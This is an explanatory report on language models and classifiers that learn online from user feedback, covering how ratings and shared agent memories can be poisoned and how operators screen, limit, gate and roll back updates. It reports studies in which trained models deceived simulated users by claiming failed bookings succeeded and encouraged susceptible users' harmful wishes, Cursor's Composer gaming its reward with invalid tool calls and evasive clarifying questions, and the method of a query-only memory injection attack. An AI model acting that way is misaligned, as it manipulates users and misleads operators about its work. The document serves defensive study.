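Most people never press a rating button, but many react to a response in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied these reactions in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their logs, and LMSYS comes from a website where people compare models. In 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and praise was rare.

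Liu and colleagues then used a language model to find feedback in many more conversations. Requests that led to praise scored slightly higher on an automated measure of toxicity than randomly chosen requests. When the researchers read the requests that led to praise, they found that users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get past the model's safety training and praised it to encourage it to go further.

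The difference in toxicity was small, and the automated labels were unreliable. On the fully labelled conversations, the program matched the researchers' choice between praise, complaint and neither only 55% of the time. But even a small difference could matter if an operator trains the model to make every praised response more probable. Few users praise anything, so those who do strongly influence what the operator counts as success.

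Many of these people probably just wanted the next answer in the same conversation and weren't thinking about training. Like the man who labels his cat "duck" to amuse a friend, they would be changing the model for others by accident.

Liu and colleagues also trained two models with 7 billion parameters on the praise and complaints, using KTO. On a benchmark of difficult requests, feedback from LMSYS lowered one model's score from 26.0 to 21.3, while feedback from WildChat raised the other's from −19.0 to 11.7.

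*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) disputes the view that user feedback is mostly noise. In its experiments, models revised faulty answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. In real conversations, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. A small model did so 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it.

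Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the tests for hiding this benefit. Researchers often ask another language model to judge which of two answers is better. In cases where the large model fixed the problem with the complaint but missed it without, the judge chose correctly only 34% of the time. This result also calls for caution, because the program used to check whether an answer had fixed a real user's problem agreed only weakly with human checkers. The study also had the models revise single answers and did not retrain them, so complaints may well be useful for repairing one conversation and still be poor training data for everyone else's.

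One of their own findings suggests this. They had a model decide whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% passed. In one example, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The correction is honest and right for that person, but if the operator trains on it without the context, other people who ask for pasta will get vegan recipes.

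Newer methods let a user's words influence a model more than a thumbs-up does. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes one that needs no ratings or reward model. The method compares the probability the model gave each token of its answer with the probability it would have given that token if it had already seen the user's next message. Training then moves the model towards the second set of probabilities. On WildChat conversations, this improved how well models followed instructions without making them worse at other tasks. But a user of such a system could write out the change they wanted, instead of waiting for the model to produce something they could reward.

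Meta has relied less on its users' ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta took its main reward signal from trained annotators, because the signals from users remained noisy even after heavy filtering. It tried five kinds of user signal, including "love" reactions and written comments. It kept two, thumbs-up reactions and whether the user kept chatting, and used them only to help select example answers for training.

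Meta also removes near-duplicate prompts and limits each character to 3% of the conversations to keep the data varied. Removing duplicates might also discard most of an attack that repeats almost the same prompt a hundred times.

Paid annotators also disagree. Nie and colleagues had three people compare each pair of responses. Training raised one reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed. The gain was only from 59% to 60% when accuracy was measured against the choice of one annotator picked at random, because noise in those test labels hid most of the improvement.

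### Models that treat susceptible users differently

Suppose 98% of users would object to harmful encouragement and 2% would welcome it. A language model can answer people differently, so it can get the most approval by encouraging the 2% and behaving well with everyone else. If it had to give everyone the same answer, the majority's feedback would outweigh the minority's.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training could produce this result. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, talk with users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained it on the simulated users' ratings with KTO, then repeated the process. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist. Users whose background descriptions suggested they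 were gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for supporting harmful wishes.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. These susceptible users supplied most of the ratings in conversations with those cues, much as the pranksters supplied all of the bird app's cats. The model learned to treat these users differently even when it wasn't told outright that they were gullible.

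Standard tests did not detect the change when 2% of users were susceptible, as the trained model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but didn't help much in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

A filter that removed harmful conversations before training had mixed results. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The filter stopped this, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

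No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the clues to each user's character into the conversations. Real users may give fewer clues, and a company would probably notice some of these behaviours before release. The experiment is best read as showing that averaging over many users doesn't protect a minority whose conversations look different. Williams and colleagues point out that this harm can happen without anyone intending it.

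### A new version every five hours

Cursor, whose code-suggestion model already learned from users within hours, now applies the approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor's system collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and uses these to adjust all of the model's parameters. It then runs tests on the new version and releases it if the results aren't significantly worse than before.

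In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself and gave no margins of error.

Ratings are most informative about the model whose responses were rated, so it helps to train on them quickly. Meta found something similar when it trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from recent conversations and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The first copy did 10.6% better on a measure of how much people used it. Meta's reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted those choices correctly 73% of the time, but was right only 56% to 58% of the time on later batches.

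*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tests a method that updates both the reward model and the language model as people's choices arrive, which is online learning in the full sense. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched the performance of conventional training on 200,000. A method that learns more from each choice may also be more affected by dishonest choices.

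Frequent releases leave less time to notice a mistake before the next one. After releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI took about two days to conclude that the model was misbehaving. In that time, a company releasing a version every five hours could have released nine more versions, each trained on users' reactions to the previous one.

Cursor describes two cases in which training raised Composer's reward without making it more useful. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to open files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the command was invalid. Suppose a success scores 1 point and a failure loses 1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt scores −0.4 points on average, while an invalid command scores zero. Training therefore made invalid commands more common on tasks where the model was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid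 commands as failures.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward. It couldn't simply penalise all clarifying questions, because some are useful.

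A learned reward model can fail in the same way. The reward model trained on user conversations rated responses from the twelfth version of Meta's model above those from the previous version 70.7% of the time. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, people used the product 2.9% less, so the second reward model was closer to the truth. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce responses for which the first reward model's predictions were unreliable. They now treat a score above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models' scores, as a warning.

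### Steering the model or gaming the signal

In Hillel and colleagues' attack, the false claim spread because someone had rewarded it, whereas no user had rewarded an invalid command in Cursor's first case. The operator needs to tell these cases apart because they need different fixes. If users are steering the model, the operator has to decide whose ratings to count. If the problem comes from a flaw in how ratings are converted into rewards, excluding users will not help, and the operator has to correct the calculation.

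One way to separate these cases is to ask whether users would give the same ratings if they could see everything the model had done. An attacker who plants a claim would, and so would users who praise a model for answering a request it should have refused. In the simulated booking conversations, a traveller who learned that there was no ticket would presumably withdraw the thumbs-up, so the model was being rewarded because of what users couldn't see.

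GPT-4o's sycophancy falls between the two. Some users like being agreed with and would keep rewarding it, while others may have enjoyed a flattering answer and later regretted a decision they based on it. The ratings from that week don't distinguish these groups, which may be why OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users has an advantage over training in a simulation. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward just gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to finish will complain, so each exploit becomes a bug report. This is plausible for code, because programmers soon find out if it doesn't run, but less so for personal advice, where the harm may appear months later or the user may never connect it with the chatbot. The argument also depends, as they say, on the reward capturing what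 users want.

### A frozen model with a shared memory

Some systems can change what they tell users without changing any parameters. For example, developers often give a memory to agents, which are language models that can take actions such as searching a database. The memory stores past requests and how the agent handled them. When a new request arrives, the agent looks up similar requests in its memory and uses them as examples. If all users share the memory, one person's requests can affect how the agent handles another's.

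*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes an attack on an agent that stores its past reasoning and reuses it for later requests. The attacker can't open or edit this memory and can only send requests. These requests mention a term the victim is likely to use, and they are worded to make the agent write out reasoning that ends in the action the attacker wants. The agent stores that reasoning, then retrieves and follows it when the victim makes an ordinary request with the same term. In one example, a request about one patient's prescription makes the agent fetch another patient's.

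A frozen model with a shared memory can still undergo user-induced drift. The nearest-neighbour version of the bird app is similar, since it has no parameters to update but changes its answer after three mislabelled cats. An operator who checked only the model's parameters would find no change after the attack.

The attack depends on the shared memory. Separate memories, like personal models, would confine any drift to the user who caused it, but developers have reasons to share memory across users. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents a system that lets agents reuse what they have learned from other people's tasks while keeping each person's preferences separate. Like an operator who trains on the vegan pasta correction, such a system has to decide which lessons apply to everyone.

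A bad memory takes effect immediately, while a bad rating has no effect until the next round of training. The memory's effect is also much easier to undo, because the operator can find the stored case that the agent retrieved and delete it. Preference tuning spreads the influence of a hundred false ratings over billions of parameters, so there is no single entry to delete.

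## Screening examples, limiting updates and reversing them

Keeping a false example out of a model is easier than removing its influence afterwards, so most defences act before or during the update. Defences that act after the update test the new version and restore an older one if the new one is bad. With all of these defences, making the app harder to fool usually also makes it slower to accept a true correction from an honest user.

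### Filtering by size

The simplest screen ignores inputs that are too large. An input's size is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and the learner drops anything above a limit $R$. Wang and colleagues proved that this hardly helps. Suppose the attacker wants the model to end up within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a set of target parameters whose own size is $\lambda$. Then it is enough to add about

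$$C \log\left(\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

examples, where $C$ depends on the limit.

The logarithm appears because the attacker can send examples that each move the model straight towards the target, closing a similar fraction of the remaining gap. If each example closes 1%, as each mislabelled cat did in the bird app, 69 examples halve the gap and about 460 reduce it to a hundredth of its original size.

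Lowering the limit $R$ reduces the effect each example can have on the classifier. When $R$ is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of examples an attacker needs, but it also rejects more examples from honest users. The filter doesn't use the label, so it treats a cat labelled "duck" the same as that cat labelled "not a bird".

### What a trusted labeller can and cannot prevent

If trusted staff label the photographs, users control only the pictures, which can put some targets out of their reach. The reason lies in the update rule. In the two-class classifier that Wang and colleagues studied, each update is

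$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, s_t\, y_t x_t$$

where $y_t$ is +1 or −1 and $s_t$ is the probability the model gave to the wrong label. Since $\eta$ and $s_t$ are positive, the total change is always a sum of positive multiples of the products $y_t x_t$. If all the products lie in a convex region, so does their weighted average, and the total change points in the same direction as that average. An attacker whose target lies in a direction that the region misses can therefore never reach it.

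Suppose the bird app describes each photograph with two numbers. The "bill" number is positive for ducks and negative for cats, and the "water" number is positive for ponds and negative for sofas. The app multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and answers "duck" if the total is positive.

Every correctly labelled photograph raises the weight on bills. A duck has a positive bill number and the label +1, while a cat has a negative bill number and the label −1, so the product of bill number and label is positive for both. Correctly labelled photographs therefore cannot make the classifier treat a bill as evidence that an animal is not a duck, however many it learns from.

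The weight on water is not protected in this way. Suppose the weights start at 1 for bills and 0 for water, and a photograph of a cat on a sofa has the numbers −1 for bills and −2 for water. Its total is −1, so the app correctly rejects it. A prankster uploads photographs of ducks on sofas with their bills half hidden, whose numbers are 0.2 and −2, and the staff label them "duck". Once the updates have added 0.3 times these numbers to the weights, the weights are 1.06 and −0.6. The cat's total is then 0.14, so the app calls it a duck, even though every label was correct.

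Staff would also need to label some cats on sofas, because correctly labelled ones would push the water weight back up. Wang and colleagues proved that for targets between the impossible and the easy ones, the attack can be anything from rapid to impossible. They didn't test this defence in experiments because they had no suitable labelling functions for their real datasets.

Staff time is the main cost. Labelling a million photographs a month at ten seconds each takes about 2,800 hours, or 17 people working full time, and few people know thousands of species well enough to identify the one in each photograph that quickly.

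### Distance filters and slab filters

An operator can also reject examples that look unusual for their label. Wang and colleagues tested two such filters. Both compute the centroid, or average position, of each class from a clean set of examples that the attacker can't tamper with.

The distance-to-centroid filter rejects an example if it lies too far from the centroid of its label in any direction. The slab filter measures only how far the example lies from that centroid along the line joining the two centroids. For an input $x$ with label $y$, it computes

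$$\left|(\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top (x - \mu_y)\right|$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two centroids and $\mu_y$ is the one for the example's label. It rejects the example if the result exceeds a threshold.

Suppose real ducks vary by up to 1 along the line from ducks to cats, but by up to 9 in ways unrelated to being a duck, such as lighting. A distance filter that accepts all real ducks needs a limit of about 9.1, so it also accepts a cat labelled "duck" that lies 8 along the line in ordinary light. A slab filter can set its limit at 1 along the line and reject the cat.

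Because the centroids stay fixed, a prankster can't shift these filters with a series of slightly odd photographs, but the filters also can't adapt to legitimate changes. If a new camera moves every real duck photograph from 0 to 2 along the line, a slab filter with a limit of 1 rejects them all until the operator collects a new clean set.

In one set of experiments, the attacker added 80 to 200 false examples at the end of the stream, trying to reverse the classifier's answers. The tasks were diagnosing breast tumours, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and two kinds of image recognition. The size filter did worst. The slab filter had the widest range of settings at which no attack worked, including settings that kept 70% to 80% of the honest examples.

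Even those settings discard at least a fifth of the honest examples. The filter drops the ducks that look least like the average duck. Photos of young birds or from odd angles may be exactly what the app needs to learn from.

In another set of experiments, Wang and colleagues counted errors throughout learning while an attacker who couldn't see future examples supplied a tenth of the stream. The slab filter again did best. Each filter's error rate was usually lowest when it kept 70% or 90% of the honest examples. Looser settings let the attack through, while stricter ones left too few examples to learn from.

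The damage depended on the task as well as the filter. Attacks did the least damage to tumour diagnosis, which uses nine numbers per case, and the most to film review classification, which uses 100. When filters were weak, attacks caused more errors on reviews than there were false examples.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference with two artificial tasks, in which the attacker adds one false example for every ten honest ones. In the first task, each input is a single number, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the honest examples. In the second, each input has 10,000 numbers, but each honest example carries information about only one of them. The attacker then has a more than 99% chance of causing errors on at least half of the first million honest examples. This is possible because one false example can slightly shift all 10,000 parameters, while an honest one corrects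 only one.

A filter's success at blocking attacks must also be weighed against its effect on honest use. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that one defence in a question-answering system for building regulations met its security target by refusing most questions. The defence lowered accuracy on unpoisoned data by 58 to 74 points.

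### Rejecting examples that make the model worse

An operator can train the model with and without an example and compare the results on a trusted set, rather than judge the example by how it looks. This method, called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), began as a defence for spam filters. According to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), it discards examples whose harm exceeds a threshold based on the average impact of the training examples. It needs a sizable trusted set, and the number of classifiers to train grows in proportion to the number of examples.

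RONI has difficulty with attacks that spread their effect over many examples. Suppose the bird app's trusted set contains cats at 8. The first 137 mislabelled cats don't change how the app classifies these trusted cats, so RONI accepts them. The 138th would, so RONI rejects it and every one after it. The app still classifies the trusted cats correctly, but the duck prototype is already at 5.98, and the app has been calling squirrels ducks since the 29th mislabelled cat. RONI doesn't detect this if the trusted set has no squirrels.

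Measuring a continuous loss instead of counting wrong answers would reveal the harm from each cat photograph earlier. It would also penalise genuine photographs of unusual ducks, because they move the prototype in the same direction.

A targeted version, tRONI, checks only the effect on one classification that the operator wants to protect. This helps if the operator already suspects that someone is trying to make the classifier label cats as ducks, but not if the target is unknown. Either version can also block real changes. If the trusted set still uses a toucan's old name, correct labels with the new name lower the classifier's score on that set, so RONI rejects them.

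### Caps and reputation

If each account can submit only one mislabelled cat, the prank takes 138 accounts instead of one. *Enforcing Bulk Mail Classification* describes an early design of this kind for spam reports. Internet providers check each complaint against their own records, so people can complain only about mail they received, and the providers can easily limit each person to one complaint per message.

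The bird app can't copy this exactly, because its users create the photographs. It could limit how many labels one account contributes for each species per month, and count near-identical pictures as one. Attackers can buy more accounts, so a cap makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. A cap also wastes the work of the most helpful users, because a birder who has identified 100,000 observations for other people would exceed almost any limit low enough to stop a prankster.

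Weighting users by reputation avoids some of this waste. Suppose the operator occasionally shows people photographs whose labels it already knows and records how often they answer correctly. If there are two possible labels and people make mistakes independently, the best weight for a user who is right with probability $q$ is

$$\ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

A user who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The more reliable user therefore outweighs five users who are right 60% of the time.

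Users' mistakes about coots aren't independent, because the bird's resemblance to a duck misleads most of them. Reputation based on agreement with other users would therefore reward people who answer "duck" and penalise the few birders who answer "coot". Testing users on photographs already known to show coots would correctly identify those birders as reliable.

Pranksters can also earn a reputation before they misuse it. If the app requires 20 correct answers before trusting an account, 138 accounts have to supply 2,760 of them. Pranksters can do this easily if the test photographs are easy, because they can just accept the app's suggestions. The operator should test people on photographs that the app finds difficult, and perhaps keep a separate reputation for each group of species. Requiring a reputation disadvantages honest newcomers, because the app gives little weight to their corrections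 until they have proved themselves.

### Limiting each update

Smaller update steps slow honest corrections as well as pranks. However small the constant step, getting the classifier to label cats as ducks takes about twice as many false labels as the number of honest labels needed to move it halfway to a real change. Using a running mean that already includes 10,000 ducks raises that ratio only to three to one.

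An operator can instead cap a prototype's total movement per day. If the duck prototype can move by at most 0.1 a day, a burst of cat photos would need at least 60 days to move it from 0 to 6, which gives the operator time to notice. But the app would also need at least 20 days to adapt to a new camera that shifts duck photos from 0 to 2.

Giving each user a personal copy of the model limits the damage from a bad correction to the person who made it, but it also stops other users from benefiting from good ones. Most users would never bother to teach their own app to recognise a coot. A compromise is to apply a correction immediately for the user who made it, but screen it before the shared model learns from it. The man who labels his cat "duck" as a joke sees the result at once, and strangers don't see it unless the label passes the screen. Honest users also see the app respond to their corrections,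 so they may not mind that everyone else has to wait.

### Proving a limit on the damage

Experiments can show only that certain attacks failed, but an operator may want a limit on the damage any attack could do. Computing one is hard for online learners, because the attacker can watch the model and adjust each example to its latest state. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compute such limits, which are called certificates.

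A certificate caps the attacker's average success over an unlimited time. Let $\ell(\theta)$ measure the harm when the model has parameters $\theta$. To compute a cap, one picks any function $V(\theta)$ and looks for a number $c$ such that, for every possible model and every example the attacker may send,

$$\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[V(\theta')] - V(\theta) \le c$$

Here $\theta'$ is the model after the next update, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over which example arrives. Adding these inequalities over many updates cancels all the values of $V$ except the first and last. Dividing by the number of updates shrinks the remainder towards zero, so the average harm can't exceed $c$. Finding a $V$ that gives a low $c$ is difficult.

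The method works well on the duck prototype. Let $m$ be its position, $m^2$ the harm and 0.01 the step. Suppose real ducks average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each photograph has a 5% chance of coming from an attacker, who can place it anywhere up to 8 from the centre. With $V = 100m^2$, the left side of the inequality is at most

$$-0.99m^2 + 0.792\,|m| + 0.0415$$

This has a maximum of 0.20, when $m$ is 0.4, so no attacker can make the long-run average of $m^2$ exceed 0.20. An attacker who always sends cats at 8 achieves 0.18, so the worst case is between 0.18 and 0.20.

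Cats change label only when $m$ passes 6, where $m^2$ is 36. If the average of $m^2$ is at most 0.20, $m$ can be above 6 at most 0.6% of the time. A smaller step would lower the 0.20 limit a little, but never below 0.16, because a steady supply of cats at 8 moves the average position to 0.4, whose square is 0.16, whatever the step.

The assumption about timing is harder to accept than the one about position. Under it, each photograph has the same 5% chance of being false, so the attacker chooses what to send but not when. The 138 cats that arrive in one quiet hour break this assumption. An operator could come closer to meeting it by collecting corrections for a while and then using them in random order, provided that the attacker supplies no more than 5% of them.

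The paper similarly assumes a fixed chance of poisoning, a bounded set of false examples, and a learner that either estimates an average or uses a linear classifier. The operator also needs to know roughly what honest data look like. Bose and colleagues therefore tuned the learner on related tasks, choosing settings that kept both the normal loss and the certified limit low. For example, they tuned it on pairs of digits such as 4 and 9, then tested it on 1 and 7.

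They computed certificates for poisoning rates of 1% to 5% on three image datasets. A frozen network reduced each image to 30 numbers before passing it to the classifier. None of the attacks they tried did more harm than the certified limit. The classifiers used the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every wrong answer, so a certified average loss of 0.3 would also guarantee an average error rate of at most 30%.

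In another test, they estimated averages of 20 numbers and defended the estimate by adding random noise to each update. They tuned the noise on 10 sets of artificial data, and it substantially reduced the error on 50 others. This defence wouldn't help in the bird example, because noise would only raise the limit.

*Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a summary from ServiceNow, where one of the researchers worked, presents the approach as valuable for fraud detection, image recognition and training on human feedback. The paper tested it on a simple model that predicts how people rate a chatbot's answers, but that model was also linear. The certificates have not yet been extended to deep networks, so they can't guarantee the behaviour of a large bird-recognition network.

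### Gates and the ratchet

An update gate tests the whole model instead of single examples. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* describes a design by US Navy researchers for tracking aircraft on ships' decks. Each network has a set of parameters that keeps learning and a reserved set. For the learning set to replace the reserved set, the learning set must meet fixed safety and performance standards, and the reserved set must either fail them or perform worse. The operator can also require a person to approve the replacement.

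A monitor then watches the system and can alert its users, start retraining or shut it down. New images arrive without labels, so the monitor can't measure accuracy directly and instead uses signs such as the networks' confidence and how unfamiliar the images look. In simulations with rotated digits, retraining kept the system accurate for longer when the rotation changed slowly, but made little difference when it changed quickly.

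If the gate compares each new version with the previous one, small losses can add up. Suppose it accepts any version whose accuracy is at most 0.1 points below the previous version's. Each accepted version becomes the new standard, so after 200 updates accuracy can have fallen by 20 points, say from 90% to 70%, without a single failed test. At one release every five hours, the rate Cursor has reached, this takes about six weeks. If the gate instead compares every version with the same fixed one, the total loss can't exceed 0.1 points.

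Medical researchers call this ratchet "bio-creep", because it can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software. The simulation measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was allowed to be up to five points worse on one measure if it was better on the other.

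In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Any two updates in a row therefore made both measures 1.25 points worse. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the specificity of the last approved version.

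| What the gate compares a new version with | Steady decline, starting at 78.7% | Improvement, then ups and downs, starting at 69.7% |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Comparing each candidate with the first version prevents small losses from adding up until the software is far below its starting level, but the software can still lose whatever it has gained since. A gate that compares each candidate with every approved version prevents both problems, because it rejects any candidate that performs far worse than the best version so far.

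A gate can also approve bad versions by chance. One that wrongly passes 5% of bad versions will let through about ten of every 200. Feng and colleagues therefore gave their strictest gate an error budget, which limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over a window of about 15 rounds. This slowed good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, specificity averaged 75.3% over 20 rounds with this gate, 77.0% with the gate based only on the last version, and 79.0% with no gate.

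A tolerance of 0.1 points also requires a large test set. Suppose two versions of the classifier label 1% of photographs differently. With 10,000 test photographs, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.1 points, as large as the tolerance. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 points requires 250,000 photographs.

These safeguards work best when the right answers don't change over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier protections against bio-creep control errors only if the data keep the same distribution. Feng and colleagues saw this problem in their own simulations. When no version stayed the best for long, the strict gate approved some that looked good only briefly, and average specificity was 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for never updating. They suggest that experts could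 do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic gate in between.

### Updates that break right answers

An update can pass a gate by raising average accuracy while it breaks answers that people rely on. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, propose two measures that reveal this:

$$\text{BTC} = \frac{\text{examples both versions get right}}{\text{examples the old version gets right}}$$

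$$\text{BEC} = \frac{\text{examples both versions get wrong}}{\text{examples the new version gets wrong}}$$

Backward trust compatibility (BTC) falls when the new version gets examples wrong that the old version got right. Backward error compatibility (BEC) falls when a larger share of the new version's mistakes are ones the old version didn't make.

Even without new data, retraining can make a classifier lose some answers it previously got right. Srivastava and colleagues repeatedly trained pairs of simple credit-risk classifiers on the same examples, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The classifiers averaged 70.5% accuracy, but the second in a pair got 5.5% of the first one's right answers wrong. A rule that rejected any update that lost a right answer would therefore block almost every update.

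When errors in new data are concentrated in a few classes, an update can make a classifier much worse on some classes even as its overall accuracy rises. In a character-recognition test, the new version learned from five times as many examples as the old one, but a quarter of the labels for easily confused pairs, such as the digit 0 and the letter "o", were swapped. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit 0 and from 79% to 21% on the capital letter Z, whose labels had not been swapped.

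A company might use this program to look for fake names on expense receipts, such as "Nlke" with a lower-case L. Srivastava and colleagues estimated that the chance of misreading at least one letter in that name would rise from 55% to 86%. The fraud team would suddenly miss more fraud, even though the people who maintain the character reader would see a 13-point improvement.

Checking accuracy separately for each label would have caught the problem with the digit 0, but it can miss others. In a test on film reviews, Srivastava and colleagues reversed many of the labels on comedies only. At some label error rates, the update improved accuracy on both positive and negative reviews but reduced it on comedies. When 47% of the comedy labels were wrong, comedies made up 59.5% of the newly broken answers, compared with 20% when none were wrong. An operator can therefore use a list of broken answers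 to find a group they hadn't thought to check.

For the bird app, such a list would quickly show that the app had started labelling cats as ducks, but only if the trusted set included cats. During training, the operator could also give extra weight to examples that the old version got right, so that the new version is penalised more for getting them wrong. When Srivastava and colleagues tried this with mislabelled cars and trucks, it improved both accuracy and compatibility but didn't fully repair the damage to those two categories.

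### Trial release and rollback

A trial release gives the new version to a small share of users first, which limits the harm from any mistake the gate has missed. It works well for common problems but badly for rare ones. If users photograph 200 cats a day, a trial with 1% of users will include about two of those photos, and a person who gets a wrong answer may not report it. The result also depends on what the operator measures, as OpenAI found when its A/B test of GPT-4o relied on the same ratings that had made the model sycophantic.

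If a bad version gets through, the operator can restore a saved one, as OpenAI did within about a day. Rollback is quick, but it discards everything honest users have taught the model since that version was saved. The operator also has to know when the trouble started. If a prank has been going on for three weeks, yesterday's version already contains most of the damage.

An operator who has kept the examples can do better by restoring a version from before the prank and replaying the later examples without the suspicious corrections. The duck prototype can be fixed without replaying anything, because the effect of each label fades at a known rate and the operator can calculate what remains of each false one and subtract it. A large network has no such formula, so the operator has to retrain it.

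Restoring the model without cleaning the data fixes the problem only until the next training run. If users accepted the bad version's suggestions, those labels are still in the database, and a model that learns from them will repeat the same mistakes. The operator therefore needs to record which labels people entered themselves, which they accepted, and which version suggested the accepted ones.

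### Speed against resistance

If $k$ users can teach the app a true new label without supplying other evidence, $k$ users can also teach it a false one. As argued earlier, a real change and a campaign can produce the same stream of examples, so the operator cannot set a different $k$ for each.

A high $k$ hurts honest users most where there are few of them. Suppose the app adopts a new label only after 100 different people have entered it. If two more people enter a rare duck's new name each week, the app needs almost a year to learn it. But 100 pranksters coordinating in a group chat can teach it a false name in an evening.

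The only way to improve this trade-off is to use evidence that a false campaign can't easily produce, such as a published checklist or an expert's judgement. Three users could be enough to send the rare duck to a reviewer, who would decide whether to change its label. A hundred pranksters could then take up some of the reviewer's time, but they couldn't change the label by themselves.

### Choosing not to learn online

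For a stable problem, such as telling cats from ducks, the operator may have no good reason to accept the trade-off. An app that learns from a correction within the hour is little better than one that learns from it at the next release. The operator can instead freeze the model between releases and train each new version on labels that its staff have checked.

Users' corrections are still useful in such a system for choosing which photographs staff should label, rather than as training labels themselves. When many people disagree with the app about a photograph, staff can label it and similar ones, which is far less work than labelling a million a month. Corrections won't reveal mistakes that users share, such as calling coots ducks, so staff also need to check some photographs at random.

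Waiting for checked labels works less well for spam, because a filter that waits a month would miss the messages spammers invented in the meantime. But an operator can have parts of one system learn at different speeds. The spam filter could adjust quickly to new wording, while a slower process, with checks before each update, decides which senders to trust.

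## Why requirements on outputs are hard to meet for a system that changes

A rule for the bird app such as "never call a cat a duck" is an output requirement, which sets which answers are acceptable. A rule such as "test every new version before release" is a process requirement, which sets how the operator must build, test, monitor or correct the app. If the operator tests every version only on photographs of ducks, the process requirement is met, but the app may still call a cat a duck.

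*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly distinguishes "substantive" from "process" regulation. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. The paper argues that process rules usually burden developers less. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, also favour rules about how companies manage risk, because they think fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI.

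The usual objection to requirements on process is that a process can run perfectly and still produce bad answers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) raises this objection to the European Union's AI Act, arguing that most of the Act's duties guarantee that monitoring exists but not that anyone avoids harm. Someone who photographs a cat benefits from the operator's tests only if the app then gives the right answer.

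### Four requirements for the bird app

Let $f_t(x)$ be the app's answer to photograph $x$ at time $t$. The simplest output requirement uses a list $S$ of photographs, each with its right answer $y$:

$$f_t(x) = y \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \text{ in } S \text{ and every } t$$

If the list includes a cat at 8, the original app breaks this requirement at the 138th mislabelled cat, and an operator who checks the list after every update finds out immediately. But the app has been calling squirrels ducks since the 29th mislabelled cat, and the operator learns this only if the list includes squirrels. A program could also meet the requirement by looking up the listed answers in a table, even if it answered everything else badly.

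An accuracy floor covers more than a list:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[f_t(x) = y\big] \ge c \quad \text{at every } t$$

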